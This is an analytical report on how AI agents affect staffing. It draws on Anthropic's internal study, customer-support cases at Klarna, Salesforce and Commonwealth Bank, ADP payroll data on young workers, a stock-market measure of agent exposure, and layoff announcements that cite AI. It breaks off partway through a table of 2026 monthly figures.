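Anthropic's October 2026 study covers many functions at once, but without random assignment. Wilmers and colleagues combined employment records, AI usage logs, output measures, a staff survey, calendars, company chat messages and interviewers' scorecards for job candidates. They also interviewed 17 employees.

By August, the ratio had reached six agent hours for every employee hour. According to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, the count covers only sessions that an employee started and directs. It adds up the hours of agents that run in parallel and assumes that each employee works 40 hours a week. Six to one is therefore 240 agent hours per employee per week, or an average of 1.4 agents running day and night for every employee. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to one. 爱范儿's *看完Anthropic内部工作报告，真替应届生捏把汗*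 (2026) notes that six times the hours does not mean six times the output.

The ratio is more useful as a measure of speed. Agent hours of all kinds first exceeded human hours in March. By August, the ratio was six to one for employee-directed sessions alone, so with the agents that run on their own included, it had doubled about every two months or faster.

Output per person rose too. Engineers submitted 5.1 times as many code changes each as in December 2025. To separate the effect of agents from everything else that was changing, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. An engineer counted as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions. The model is roughly

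output of engineer i in month t = αᵢ + γₜ + β × (1 if engineer i has adopted agents by month t, otherwise 0)

Here αᵢ accounts for each engineer's normal productivity, γₜ accounts for whatever affected everyone in that month, and β is the extra output after adoption. The estimate of β was large and positive, but engineers chose when to adopt. Someone who starts a big new project may adopt agents that month but would have written more code anyway, and β would include the whole increase. Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that adoption was not random.

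They also compared code that agents wrote with code that the same people wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase. Both were deleted or reversed equally often. That is reassuring, but the deletion measure covers only 90 days, and people can't be reading most of what agents produce. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) cites the study's figures for the time needed to read one week of an employee's agent output at 250 words a minute: 12 hours in marketing, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance, and 424 in engineering and research.

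Human attention is now the bottleneck for the agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that agents spent 80 percent of session time waiting for a person. Hochstein notes that the study doesn't cover whether keeping agents busy matters to the business, and an idle agent costs far less than an idle engineer. The waiting does suggest that faster models alone would not speed up this work much.

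Employees also spend more of their effort managing agents, for example by writing instructions for them or building screens to monitor them. This "meta-work" rose from 10 to 22 percent of employees' sessions with Claude, and reached 29 percent in the infrastructure group. The study measured these shares by having an automatic classifier read 2,000 one-line summaries of chats. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which relays the Guardian's coverage, gives the 22 percent as a share of employees' time, which is broader than what the study measured.

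Each of Anthropic's sales representatives closed more deals, and its legal team processed more contracts. But the company's revenue was growing very fast, and representatives close more deals when customers are eager to buy. The company was also looking for more salespeople even as each one closed more deals. Epoch AI's *Go-to-market is the top hiring category at OpenAI and Anthropic* found that sales and related work grew from 17 to 31 percent of Anthropic's open positions in a year.

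### Substitution in a company that tripled in size

Between early 2025 and mid-2026, the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27 to 9 percent, and the junior share of its technical staff fell from 21 to 14 percent. In non-technical departments, juniors remained about a quarter of both hires and staff. The timing also suggests that AI was a cause. Managers in core technical teams began to talk about needing fewer juniors in January 2026, as they found that Claude could write code and track down bugs. In an April survey, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI.

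But these are shares of a company that tripled in size in a year, as Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) stresses. IT之家's *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (2026) adds that technical staff fell from 61 to 56 percent of the workforce. For every 1,000 employees at the start, the figures work out roughly as follows:

| | Start | After tripling |
|---|---|---|
| All employees | 1,000 | 3,000 |
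| Technical staff | 610 | 1,680 |
| Junior technical staff | 128 | 235 |
| Junior technical staff if their share had stayed at 21% | 128 | 353 |

The number of junior technical employees therefore grew by more than 80 percent while their share fell by a third. Anthropic has 118 fewer junior positions than it would have had if that share had stayed the same. Agents replaced junior employees in those positions only if agents now do the work. If Anthropic instead hired an experienced engineer for each of those positions, total employment is the same and only people starting their careers lose jobs.

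A different comparison gives a far larger number. If the output of all technical staff had grown as much as engineers' code changes, Anthropic would have needed 5.1 times as many people to produce it without agents, or almost 6,900 more per 1,000 original employees, but it would never have hired that many. In an earlier survey (Anthropic, 2025), 132 of its engineers and researchers estimated that 27 percent of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. By the method used for Intercom's support desk, substitution at Anthropic is somewhere between zero and those 6,900 jobs per 1,000 original employees, and nobody can observe what the company would have been like without agents.

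At least one small function did pass to AI. A product design team used to write short texts for Anthropic's website, including the greetings on Claude's home page. In spring 2026 the team began using AI to write them and moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Nobody lost a job, so this was substitution without displacement. Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports that employees with at least a year at the company were 50 percent more likely to change departments in a given month than they had been in 2025. Moving people is much easier in a company that is constantly creating positions.

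Headcount also leaves out outsourced workers, who are on another company's payroll. According to 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, Anthropic kept its administrative staff small through assistant agents, automated reviews and outsourced support tickets.

Researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the study's motives and framing, and the newspaper noted that Anthropic could list on the stock market as soon as November. Large gains in output per person help sell both shares and agents. Outsiders can't check the results, because Anthropic published totals and charts without the underlying data.

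The findings may not apply elsewhere, because Anthropic's employees are mostly technical, use their own product and get new models early. Peter McCrory, who co-wrote the study, wrote in July that he had not yet seen a significant effect of AI on the US labour market, according to Fortune (2026). Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may be a leading indicator for other employers. That seems plausible for how work gets delegated, but less so for jobs. A company with steady sales and the same agents could not absorb the extra output by growing, so Anthropic's record could understate displacement at other firms.

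### Customer support at Klarna, Salesforce and Commonwealth Bank

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that its AI assistant had handled two thirds of its customer service chats in its first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. The headline of Chum (2026), *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników*, presents this as 700 dismissals. But that figure was Klarna's own estimate of the work involved, and the company bought much of its support from outside firms, so many of the people affected were never in its headcount.

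Klarna's company-wide headcount fell 38 percent, from 5,527 at the end of 2022 to 3,422 at the end of 2024, according to its stock market prospectus. 新浪网's *瑞典金融科技公司Klarna：AI帮助公司员工人数缩减40%* (2026) reports that the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, attributed the decline partly to AI and partly to people leaving during a hiring freeze. The freeze could account for nearly all of it. If a fifth of the staff left each year and the company replaced nobody, headcount would fall 36 percent in two years. AI may have helped the company manage without replacing the people who left, but we can't tell from the headcount alone.

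In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said that the focus on cost had led to lower quality, and Klarna began recruiting people so that customers could always reach a human. Klarna kept the assistant, and in November 2025 said it was doing the work of 853 full-time staff. Chum says the lesson is that complicated cases need experts. In November 2026 IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) still listed Klarna among companies bringing people back. Without a count of the new recruits, outsiders can't tell how much of the handover Klarna reversed.

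Salesforce's 2025 cut in support staff, from 9,000 people to 5,000, is consistent with its claim that the agent conducts half of customer interactions. If the total number of interactions did not change, the 5,000 people handling the other half would each have handled 10 percent fewer than before, as one would expect if the agent took the quick cases and left people the slow ones. The figures also fit an 11 percent rise in total interactions with no change in the load per person. A more exact check is impossible because Salesforce was still publishing conflicting resolution rates in 2026.

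The Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union took the case to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The union said calls were increasing and the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank withdrew the cuts, apologised and said the jobs were not redundant.

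The bank's own figure of 2,000 fewer calls a week should have raised doubts about cutting 45 jobs. A worker who takes 40 calls a day handles 200 a week, so 2,000 calls is the work of ten people, or of 20 people if each takes only 20 calls a day. The bank reversed all the announced job cuts within about a month, largely because a union could challenge the figures.

Reversals also happen outside customer support. IBTimes UK reports that Ford is rehiring workers after AI systems in quality control did not deliver what the company expected. The mistake may be similar to the one made in support. An AI that catches most defects can still miss rare and expensive ones that experienced people would catch, and a manufacturer may not discover this until those people have gone.

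### Measures that a firm can calculate

Most companies already have the data to improve on these announcements. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) presents the Anthropic study as a method any firm can copy. Four measures cover most of what matters for a single function, and their results can conflict.

Suppose a support desk had 100 employees and handled 50,000 cases a month. A year after adopting an AI agent, it has 60 employees and handles 60,000 cases a month, of which the agent closes 30,000 without human help. The company also pays an outside firm for 12 workers to handle the overflow. Each employee works 160 hours a month, and the agent runs for 4,800 hours.

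| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hours per employee hour | 4,800 ÷ 9,600 | 0.5 |
| Cases closed without a person | 30,000 ÷ 60,000 | 50% |
| Cases per employee | 60,000 ÷ 60 | 1,000, up from 500 |
| Share of the 40 lost positions that outside workers now fill | 12 ÷ 40 | 30% |

Agent hours are the easiest measure to collect and, like the running times in vendors' records, the least informative. The share of cases closed without a person comes much closer to measuring a handover, provided the company counts a case as closed only if the customer does not come back with the same problem. Cases per employee doubled here only because the calculation leaves out the outside workers. With them included, the figure is 833 cases per worker.

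All of this can be combined into an estimate of the share of the function's work that agents have taken over:

substitution share = 1 − (L₁/Q₁) ÷ (L₀/Q₀)

L is the number of people doing the work, including rehired staff and outside workers, Q is the number of cases, and 0 and 1 mark the earlier and later dates. For the support desk, this gives 1 − (72/60,000) ÷ (100/50,000), or 40 percent. At the old rate, the desk would have needed 120 people to handle 60,000 cases, but it has 72. Of the 48 jobs that make up the difference, 28 existed and disappeared, while 20 were never created. Only the 28 could involve displacement.

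The result is lower than the agent's 50 percent share of closed cases because the remaining cases are harder, and each person now handles about 417 a month instead of 500. The estimate should also include the people who maintain the agent, who often work in another department. If six engineers maintain it full-time, the share falls to 35 percent. Repeating the calculation every month with the same definitions would show how fast the handover is going, but none of the support cases above makes this possible.

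The formula works only when the amount of work is set outside the function. Customers decide how many support queries there are, and suppliers decide how many invoices arrive, but engineers and sales teams largely set their own volume. For Anthropic's engineers, the formula gives 1 − 1/5.1, or 80 percent, but much of the extra code exists only because agents made it easy to write. Revenue per employee has a similar flaw. PyTorchKR reports that Anthropic's was two to four times as high as Google's and Meta's at the same age, but demand for its product may explain this as much as its staff's use of agents.

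### Which cases become public

Published cases may not be typical, because companies choose what to announce and journalists choose what to follow up. Suppose 1,000 firms hand support work to agents. In 100 the results are excellent, in 800 they are modest, and in 100 they are bad enough to reverse. If the press covers 30 percent of the excellent cases, 1 percent of the modest ones and 20 percent of the failures, the public sees 30 excellent cases, 8 modest ones and 20 failures. More than half of the published cases would be excellent and about a third would be failures, although 80 percent of the firms had modest results.

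The firms with the most detailed records also tend to sell agents, as Anthropic, Salesforce and Intercom do. Even the interview trial has a mild version of this problem, because PSG had tried out the agent for some weeks beforehand and would have had little reason to continue with 67,000 applicants if the pilot had gone badly.

The timing of reports also distorts the evidence. Klarna published its figure of 700 after one month, when the assistant's easy successes were already visible and dissatisfied customers had hardly had time to complain. A reader collecting cases in 2024 would have counted Klarna as a success, but might have counted it as a failure in 2025. Firms would avoid most of these problems if they committed in advance to publishing the same measures after one, two and three years, whatever the results. Jabarian and Henkel did something similar in their trial by registering the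 outcomes they would measure before they had the data.

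## What payrolls and job postings show

Payroll records and job postings cover thousands of employers, can be available to researchers within weeks, and do not depend on what companies choose to announce. But neither source records whether a firm uses agents, so researchers must infer AI's role from which workers, occupations and firms change most.

### The 19 percent gap

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million US workers. Their sample is limited to full-time workers at firms that appear in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. It includes between 3.5 and 5 million people a month.

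The researchers ranked occupations by Eloundou and colleagues' rating of how much language models could speed up their tasks, and divided them into five groups, called quintiles. Each quintile has the same number of occupations but not of workers. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), the most exposed fifth of occupations employed 38.3 percent of a similar ADP sample in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the least exposed fifth employed 6.4 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues then followed employment by age and quintile from that month:

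| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers | about +6% |
| All workers in the most exposed quintile | about +4% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed quintiles | about +10% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed quintiles | about −11% |
| Ages 22–25, all occupations | −1.9% |

Young workers in exposed occupations are at 0.89 of their starting level, while those in less exposed occupations are at 1.10. If the exposed group had kept pace, it would also be at 1.10, so the shortfall is

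1 − 0.89/1.10 = 19 percent

Besides this main result, the study finds no widespread job displacement across the economy. The gap has widened steadily, and it comes from less hiring, since young people in exposed jobs leave or lose them no more often than before. It shows up in headcounts and hardly at all in base pay. The gap is largest in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do the work for them, as classified by the Anthropic Economic Index.

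That last result is the best evidence that AI is a cause. Occupations one standard deviation higher in automating use (a typical difference between occupations) had about 10 percent lower employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds. The gap was about 4 percent for ages 26 to 30 and kept shrinking with age. More complementary use was not associated with losses among young workers, and it was associated with gains of about 2 percent for workers in their forties. A general slump in office hiring would not obviously produce this pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at reproducing knowledge people learn from textbooks and written procedures, and worse at reproducing what they learn through years of practice.

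The gap can widen without any loss of jobs, because it also grows when young workers take less exposed jobs instead of more exposed ones. Of every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, about 57 were in the two most exposed quintiles and 43 in the others. If five of the 57 had instead taken less exposed jobs, such as home health aide, the counts would be 52 and 48. The same formula would then give a gap of 18 percent, although all 100 people still had jobs. The actual counts are about 51 and 47, so roughly two of every 100 jobs disappeared, and the rest of the gap could come from people working in different occupations.

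### How fast the gap is growing

The gap was 15 percent in the July 2025 data, so it grew by 4 percentage points in eleven months, or about 4.4 points a year. Because both figures are rounded, the true increase could be anywhere from 3 to 5 points. Over the previous 32 months, the gap grew by an average of 5.6 points a year. It has therefore kept growing, but no faster, although the longest tasks agents could finish half the time grew from about two hours in mid-2025 to about twelve by February 2026.

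We can also convert the gap into a yearly rate for the whole workforce. The similar ADP sample had 4.6 million workers in November 2022. Of these, 7.4 percent were aged 22 to 25, and 57 percent of that age group, or about 194,000 people, worked in exposed occupations. If their employment had grown by 10 percent instead of falling by 11, there would be about 41,000 more of these jobs, which is 0.9 percent of the sample's total employment. Over 43 months, that is about 0.25 percent of the workforce a year. Even this may be too high, because we double-count people who moved to less exposed occupations and attribute the entire gap to AI.

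The monthly figures are noisier. Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard* that in June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was 4.3 percent lower than a year earlier in highly exposed jobs and flat in the least exposed jobs. In July the decline in highly exposed jobs was 3 percent. One month's figure is therefore weak evidence of a change in pace. July was the 34th consecutive month of decline. The declines began in October 2023, when AI systems could solve very few real programming problems, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab accepts that something other than AI probably caused the earliest ones. With the fullest set of controls, the fall in exposed occupations becomes statistically significant only in 2024.

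### Trends before ChatGPT, education and national surveys

The gap in young people's employment between the most and least exposed quintiles of occupations was changing long before ChatGPT. Employment in the most exposed quintile had gained about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020, during the pandemic. It lost all of that relative gain by November 2022 and has lost another 17 points since. The relative decline was roughly 5.4 points a year before ChatGPT's release and about 4.7 afterwards, so it did not get steeper.

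Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the earlier fall only undid the pandemic boom. If nothing else had been happening, the decline should have stopped once exposed occupations returned to their 2018–2019 position, but it continued for more than three years. The argument is reasonable, though it assumes that the pre-pandemic position was normal and that no other long-term change was working against these occupations.

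Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. People in exposed occupations are more likely to have a degree, and no occupation in the least exposed quintile has more than 35 percent graduates. Without controls, employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile fell 18 percent relative to the least exposed. Comparing only occupations with similar shares of graduates halves this decline to 9 percent. In the larger sample of firms that starts in 2021, the same comparison reduces the decline from 19 to 6 percent, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

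The larger estimate is better if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that degrees provide, because controlling for education then removes part of AI's own effect. The smaller estimate is better if graduates have had trouble for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, because the control then removes a bias. The first explanation is favoured by the finding that, among occupations in which fewer than 30 percent of workers have a degree, the most exposed also lost young workers while the least exposed grew. Such occupations include many bookkeeping, reception and office clerk jobs.

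National surveys show a much smaller gap. In the American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey, the difference between the most and least exposed quintiles was 2.2 points for young workers between 2022 and 2024, with a margin of error that includes zero. In the ADP sample, it was 13.2 points over the same period. The two sources nearly match in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. They differ mainly in education, health care and public administration, where exposed occupations grew faster in the survey. Part of the discrepancy may come from a change in how the Census Bureau estimates the population.

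ADP's sample also overrepresents large firms and underrepresents those with fewer than ten employees. The 19 percent figure is therefore plausible for young office workers at established companies, but probably too high for the country as a whole. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that their estimates have become more sensitive to technical choices when they control for each firm's overall hiring.

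### Interest rates, remote work and a slow hiring market

The main explanation other than AI is the rise in interest rates, which began in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. When borrowing costs more, companies cut back on expansion, and they usually stop hiring before they dismiss anyone. If software and finance firms had hired heavily while rates were low, their young office staff would have been affected first, regardless of what AI could do.

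To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for how strongly each occupation's employment had reacted to past changes in interest rates. Occupations with high exposure to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have low exposure to AI, so higher rates should have narrowed the gap. The control changed the 18 percent estimate by only a tenth of a point. However, it is based on interest-rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects how rates affect the production of goods, so it may miss their effect on office work after 2022.

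The researchers also argue that the gap kept widening well after rates had peaked. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a single lasting cut in hiring can reduce employment for years. Suppose an occupation hires 100 people a year, all aged 22, and they all stay, so it always has 400 workers aged 22 to 25. If it permanently cuts hiring by a fifth, it has 380 after one year, 360 after two, 340 after three and 320 after four, when the decline stops. A single cut in late 2022 would therefore reduce employment by 5 percent of its original level each year until late 2026, which is close to the observed pace. In reality many young workers leave sooner, so the decline would end sooner, and a gap that is still growing after three and a half years suggests that the hiring gap has also grown. If the 19 percent gap keeps growing through 2027, a one-time cut will be very hard to defend as the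 explanation.

By the same arithmetic, a hiring slowdown that affects everyone can look like an AI effect. In a second occupation, where people start at 18 and stay, cutting hiring by a fifth would not change the number of workers aged 22 to 25 for four years, because those turning 22 in that time had already been hired. After three years, the first occupation would have lost 15 percent of its young workers and the second none. Exposed occupations resemble the first, since more of them require a degree. Fortune (2026) reports that Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo made a broader version of this point in June, attributing entry-level workers' trouble to a job market with little hiring and little firing.

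Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, though the numbers for that age group are smaller and more erratic. Slow hiring therefore accounts for some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

Remote work may also explain the fall in junior hiring, because beginners are harder to train when colleagues are at home. Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied job postings and new hires in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025, and found that remote work explains the fall better than AI does. But the jobs that people can do from home are largely the ones that AI can help with. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that the two measures had a correlation of 0.7 in their data, which makes the two effects hard to separate. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the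 analysis on ADP's payrolls, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and classified people by the seniority of their role, whereas the payrolls record age.

### Measuring exposure to agents through the stock market

Exposure ratings describe what language models can do with an occupation's tasks, and they hardly distinguish a chatbot from an agent. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, tried to isolate agents. They used records from OpenRouter, the service that passes requests on to many companies' models, and counted a model's response as agentic if it ended by calling an external tool, for example to run code or query a database. The share of tokens in such responses grew very quickly:

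| Month | Total tokens (trillions) | Agentic share |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2.2 | 0.3% |
| May 2025 | 9.9 | 15.4% |
| June 2025 | 9.7 | 8.5% |
| September 2025 | 21.4 | 8.5% |
| December 2025 | 26.0 | 21.5% |
| April 2026 | 91.2 | 53.9% |
| September 2026 | 483.3 | 76.8% |

A logistic curve through the two September figures has a growth rate (k) of about 3.6 a year, so it takes about 1.2 years to go from 10 to 90 percent. That is close to the pace of scores on the Remote Labor Index and about seven times the pace of adoption in the Census survey. Token shares overstate the share of requests, however. In a sample from summer and autumn 2026, agent and coding tasks used 66.5 percent of tokens but made up only about 26 percent of requests, because each of their requests was five to six times as long as the others.

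OpenRouter does not know which employers are behind the requests, so Borri and colleagues estimated each company's exposure from its share price. They calculated how much agentic token use grew each week. For every listed company, they then took the last 26 weeks of stock returns and fitted this equation:

company's return = α + β × growth in agentic use + b × market's return + error

The returns are measured above the interest on a safe investment. The term b accounts for the stock's usual reaction to the market as a whole. The term β is the *agentic beta*, which is positive if the stock tends to do better than would be expected from the market's movement in weeks when agentic use grows fast. The researchers recalculated it every month and rescaled it to standard deviations so that companies could be compared. A company one standard deviation above the average has a higher beta than roughly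 five in six others.

The last step was to check whether companies with high betas later advertised fewer jobs. Lightcast, which collects online job advertisements, supplied 34.8 million postings from 1,784 listed companies. After controls for industry, size, past performance and other characteristics, companies with a beta one standard deviation higher had 2.11 percent lower growth in postings over the next six months and 3.20 percent lower growth over nine. A similar beta for AI use in general did not reliably predict growth in postings once the agentic beta was included.

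Borri and colleagues also studied job postings after Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a version of its coding agent that could handle longer tasks, on 29 September 2025. They fixed each company's beta at its value just before the release. Over the next six months, growth in postings was 4.73 percent lower at companies with a beta one standard deviation higher. The difference was not significant in any month before the release, and the estimate was negative in every month from October 2025 to June 2026. After six months, average postings were 6.3 percent below their pre-release level among the quarter of companies with the highest betas and 1.4 percent above it among the quarter with the lowest.

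When the equation also included the general AI beta, the decline was 4.54 percent for jobs below senior level and 0.39 percent for senior jobs, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Ads for jobs requiring at least six years' experience did not decline significantly either. Stock prices and payrolls both point to less hiring of people without much experience, and their agreement matters because they are very different sources.

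### How far to trust the agentic beta

A high beta means that a company's shares rise when agents spread, not that agents are doing its employees' work. A software company that investors expect to lose customers to agents would have a negative beta, and the method would treat it as one of the least exposed companies. Borri and colleagues did find that companies with higher betas were more likely to mention AI agents in later financial reports, by 1.4 percentage points compared with an average of 5.5 percent. That supports the measure, but mentioning agents does not prove that they took over any work.

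Individual betas are also very imprecise. If a company's shares move by about 5 percent in a typical week for company-specific reasons, 26 weeks of data give a margin of error of about plus or minus two percentage points on the weekly return associated with a typical rise in agentic use. The average for the health industry, which had the most negative beta of ten industries, was only −0.47 percentage points. Random error of this kind usually makes a relationship look weaker than it is, so it does not account for the result. But it does make beta too imprecise to judge a particular company. Without the controls, differences in beta explain less than 1 percent of the variation in how postings changed.

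OpenRouter handles about 2 percent of the world's AI tokens, and its records exclude tokens that companies buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. The small share matters because OpenRouter's customers don't seem to behave like other AI users. Its agentic tokens almost halved between May and June 2025, from 1.5 to 0.8 trillion. Agent use in the whole economy is unlikely to have fallen that much, and a few large customers switching provider could have caused the drop. The drop occurred within the 26 weeks used to calculate each company's beta before the release of Claude Code 2.0, so the main comparison depends partly on how stocks happened to move in those weeks.

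The event study also attributes to Claude Code 2.0 any other change that began to separate high-beta from low-beta companies in October 2025, when a federal shutdown also began. In the analysis that does not rely on the release, postings fell most in health, by 7.5 percent per standard deviation. This would be a surprising place for agents to have their greatest effect, because software engineering made up nearly half of agents' actions in Anthropic's records.

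Job advertisements are also an imperfect stand-in for hiring. If a company has 1,000 employees and a fifth leave each year, it advertises 200 jobs to replace them. If only 19 percent leave the next year, it advertises 190. Its postings have fallen by 5 percent, about as much as in the event study, and it has as many employees as before. This could happen without AI agents in a market with little hiring and firing. But hiring at companies that use a lot of AI may have fallen by more than their postings, because generative AI makes advertisements easier to write and employers may post jobs they don't seriously intend to fill.

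If hires fell as much as postings, the effect on staffing would still be modest. The company with 1,000 employees would normally hire about 100 people in six months. A 4.73 percent drop would mean about five fewer hires, or half a percent of its staff.

### Studies that find little or no effect

Several studies have looked for the same effects and not found them. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found that young workers in exposed occupations had lost ground, much as in the United States. But the changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged its staff to use AI, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. If AI had been the cause, firms that promoted it should have changed more. Johnston and Makridis (2026) found that US sectors with more AI exposure gained employment in data up to 2024. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* (Massenkoff and McCrory) found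 no measurable rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers.

More recent data have not settled the matter. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates look for work. They found no significant rise among recent graduates compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without a degree, even after counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) used official records of US workplaces up to the first quarter of 2026 and found that industries with workforces more exposed to AI had no larger job losses at existing workplaces than other industries in the same sector.

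International evidence is just as divided. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites research that found declines among young workers in exposed occupations in Sweden, and another study that found a relative fall in online postings for exposed occupations across 110 economies. *The Capability Transfer* (2026), however, reports that the European Central Bank attributes weakness in the euro area to the business cycle, and that the OECD thinks language models play a limited role in young people's difficulties.

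Some of the disagreement disappears when we compare what each study measured:

| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Occupations, by age | Employment to June 2026 | 19% gap at ages 22–25 |
| Borri and colleagues | Listed companies | Job postings to mid-2026 | 2–5% lower growth |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish firms that did or did not encourage AI use | Employment changes within firms | No difference |
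| Johnston and Makridis | Sectors, all ages | Employment to 2024 | Growth with exposure |
| *AI and the Two Margins of Work* | Industries, all ages | Jobs to early 2026 | No larger losses |
| Fairlie and Wu | Recent graduates and others | Unemployment, summer 2026 | No significant rise |

Studies that pool workers of all ages can easily miss an effect confined to the young. Workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations made up about 4 percent of ADP's sample, and their employment fell 11 percent. Even if everyone who accounted for that fall had become unemployed, the unemployment rate among exposed workers of all ages would have risen by only about 0.7 percentage points. Massenkoff and McCrory could not detect a rise smaller than about one point.

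Unemployment and employment measures can also both be right. A graduate who can't find a job as a programmer and becomes a stock clerk adds to the payroll gap but not to unemployment. Fairlie and Wu's finding rules out a surge of jobless graduates in 2026, but graduates may still be taking different and possibly worse jobs.

Dates matter even more for agents, because only 0.3 percent of OpenRouter's tokens were agentic in January 2025. A study whose data end in 2024, like Johnston and Makridis's, can measure the effects of chatbots but hardly any effects of agents. The Danish result has a similar limit because it concerns firms that encouraged staff to use a chatbot. That is a small change compared with rebuilding a support desk around an agent, and the Census data suggest that staffing responds more to that kind of rebuilding. Still, the Danish result is the strongest evidence against attributing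 the occupation gap to AI, because the same gap appeared at Danish firms that did little to promote AI.

A newer study, *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), separates cause and effect better by combining records of when firms adopted AI with purchasing cycles that were set in advance. A firm whose software contract comes up for renewal in March may adopt AI sooner than one that renews in November, for reasons unrelated to its hiring plans. After adoption, firms hired fewer early-career workers from outside but did not lose more of their existing staff. Demand moved towards people with advanced degrees and experience in the industry or the firm. The study measures only what happens at firms that adopt AI, so it can't show whether the people they did not hire found work elsewhere.

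New firms might employ some of these workers. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* cites research that found about 20 percent more startups in industries more exposed to AI. ADP's main sample leaves out firms founded after 2021. But so far, official records show no extra jobs at new workplaces in exposed industries, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues get similar results when they include firms that enter and leave ADP's records.

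### From occupations to functions

None of these studies measures a business function. Payrolls record job titles, and the occupations most exposed to AI do not correspond to departments. *AI and Labor Market Trends* (Chandar, 2026) lists mathematicians, court reporters and proofreaders among the most exposed. Customer service representatives come closest to matching a function, and in the ADP sample their employment has fallen among workers up to age 30 and grown among older ones. That would fit support desks that give routine cases to AI agents and keep experienced staff for the rest. But the occupation leaves out the other staff on those desks, and the sample includes contractors only if their employers are in it.

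Job advertisements could give a closer measure of staffing by business function, because they name the employer and often describe the team. Researchers could count how many people each company seeks for its support desk or accounts department. Borri and colleagues have the full text of 34.8 million postings, but they sorted them by occupation, seniority and experience. A count by function would still miss people who leave and are not replaced, unless researchers linked it to payroll records.

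In the payroll data, hiring falls first, without a rise in separations. Weaker growth in postings fits this pattern, but postings do not record who leaves a job. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of unemployment claims in California that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees. Older technologies did not always reduce hiring first. According to *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, industrial automation in the Netherlands pushed out existing workers, while robots in Germany mainly reduced openings for the young.

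The order also limits how fast the handover can be. If 30 percent of a function's staff leave each year, a company can shrink it by at most 30 percent a year without layoffs. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell by about 3 percent a year, which a hiring slowdown can easily produce. But that is an average over thousands of firms, and a few may have cut much faster. Salesforce cut its support staff by 44 percent in 2025, more than almost any company could manage by leaving jobs unfilled.

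## Layoff announcements that name AI

Cuts as large as Salesforce's usually become public through a company announcement. Every month, Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that employers pay to help dismissed staff find new work, adds up the job cuts that US employers announce and sorts them by the reason each employer gives. AI has had its own category since 2023, and its monthly total is probably the most quoted number about AI and jobs.

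### The count through November 2026

Employers cited AI for 28 percent of the job cuts they announced in November 2026 (20,992 of 75,321), according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). From January through November, they cited it for 142,393 cuts, about 21 percent of the total and 2.6 times as many as in the same months of 2025.

AI's share of announced cuts also rose because the total shrank. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, counts 692,510 announced cuts through November, down 41 percent from 2025, when the federal government was dismissing huge numbers of staff. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, AI's share this year would have been 12 percent.

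The monthly figures vary widely. The table combines releases from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, including *Challenger Report May 2026* (2026) and *Challenger Report June 2026* (2026), with a March figure from Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated* (2026) and an April figure from CME Group (2026). The combined figure for January and February and the separate figures for July and September each come from subtracting one running total from another.

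| Month of 2026 | Cuts attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| January and February | 12,304 | 8% |
| March | 15,341 | 25% |
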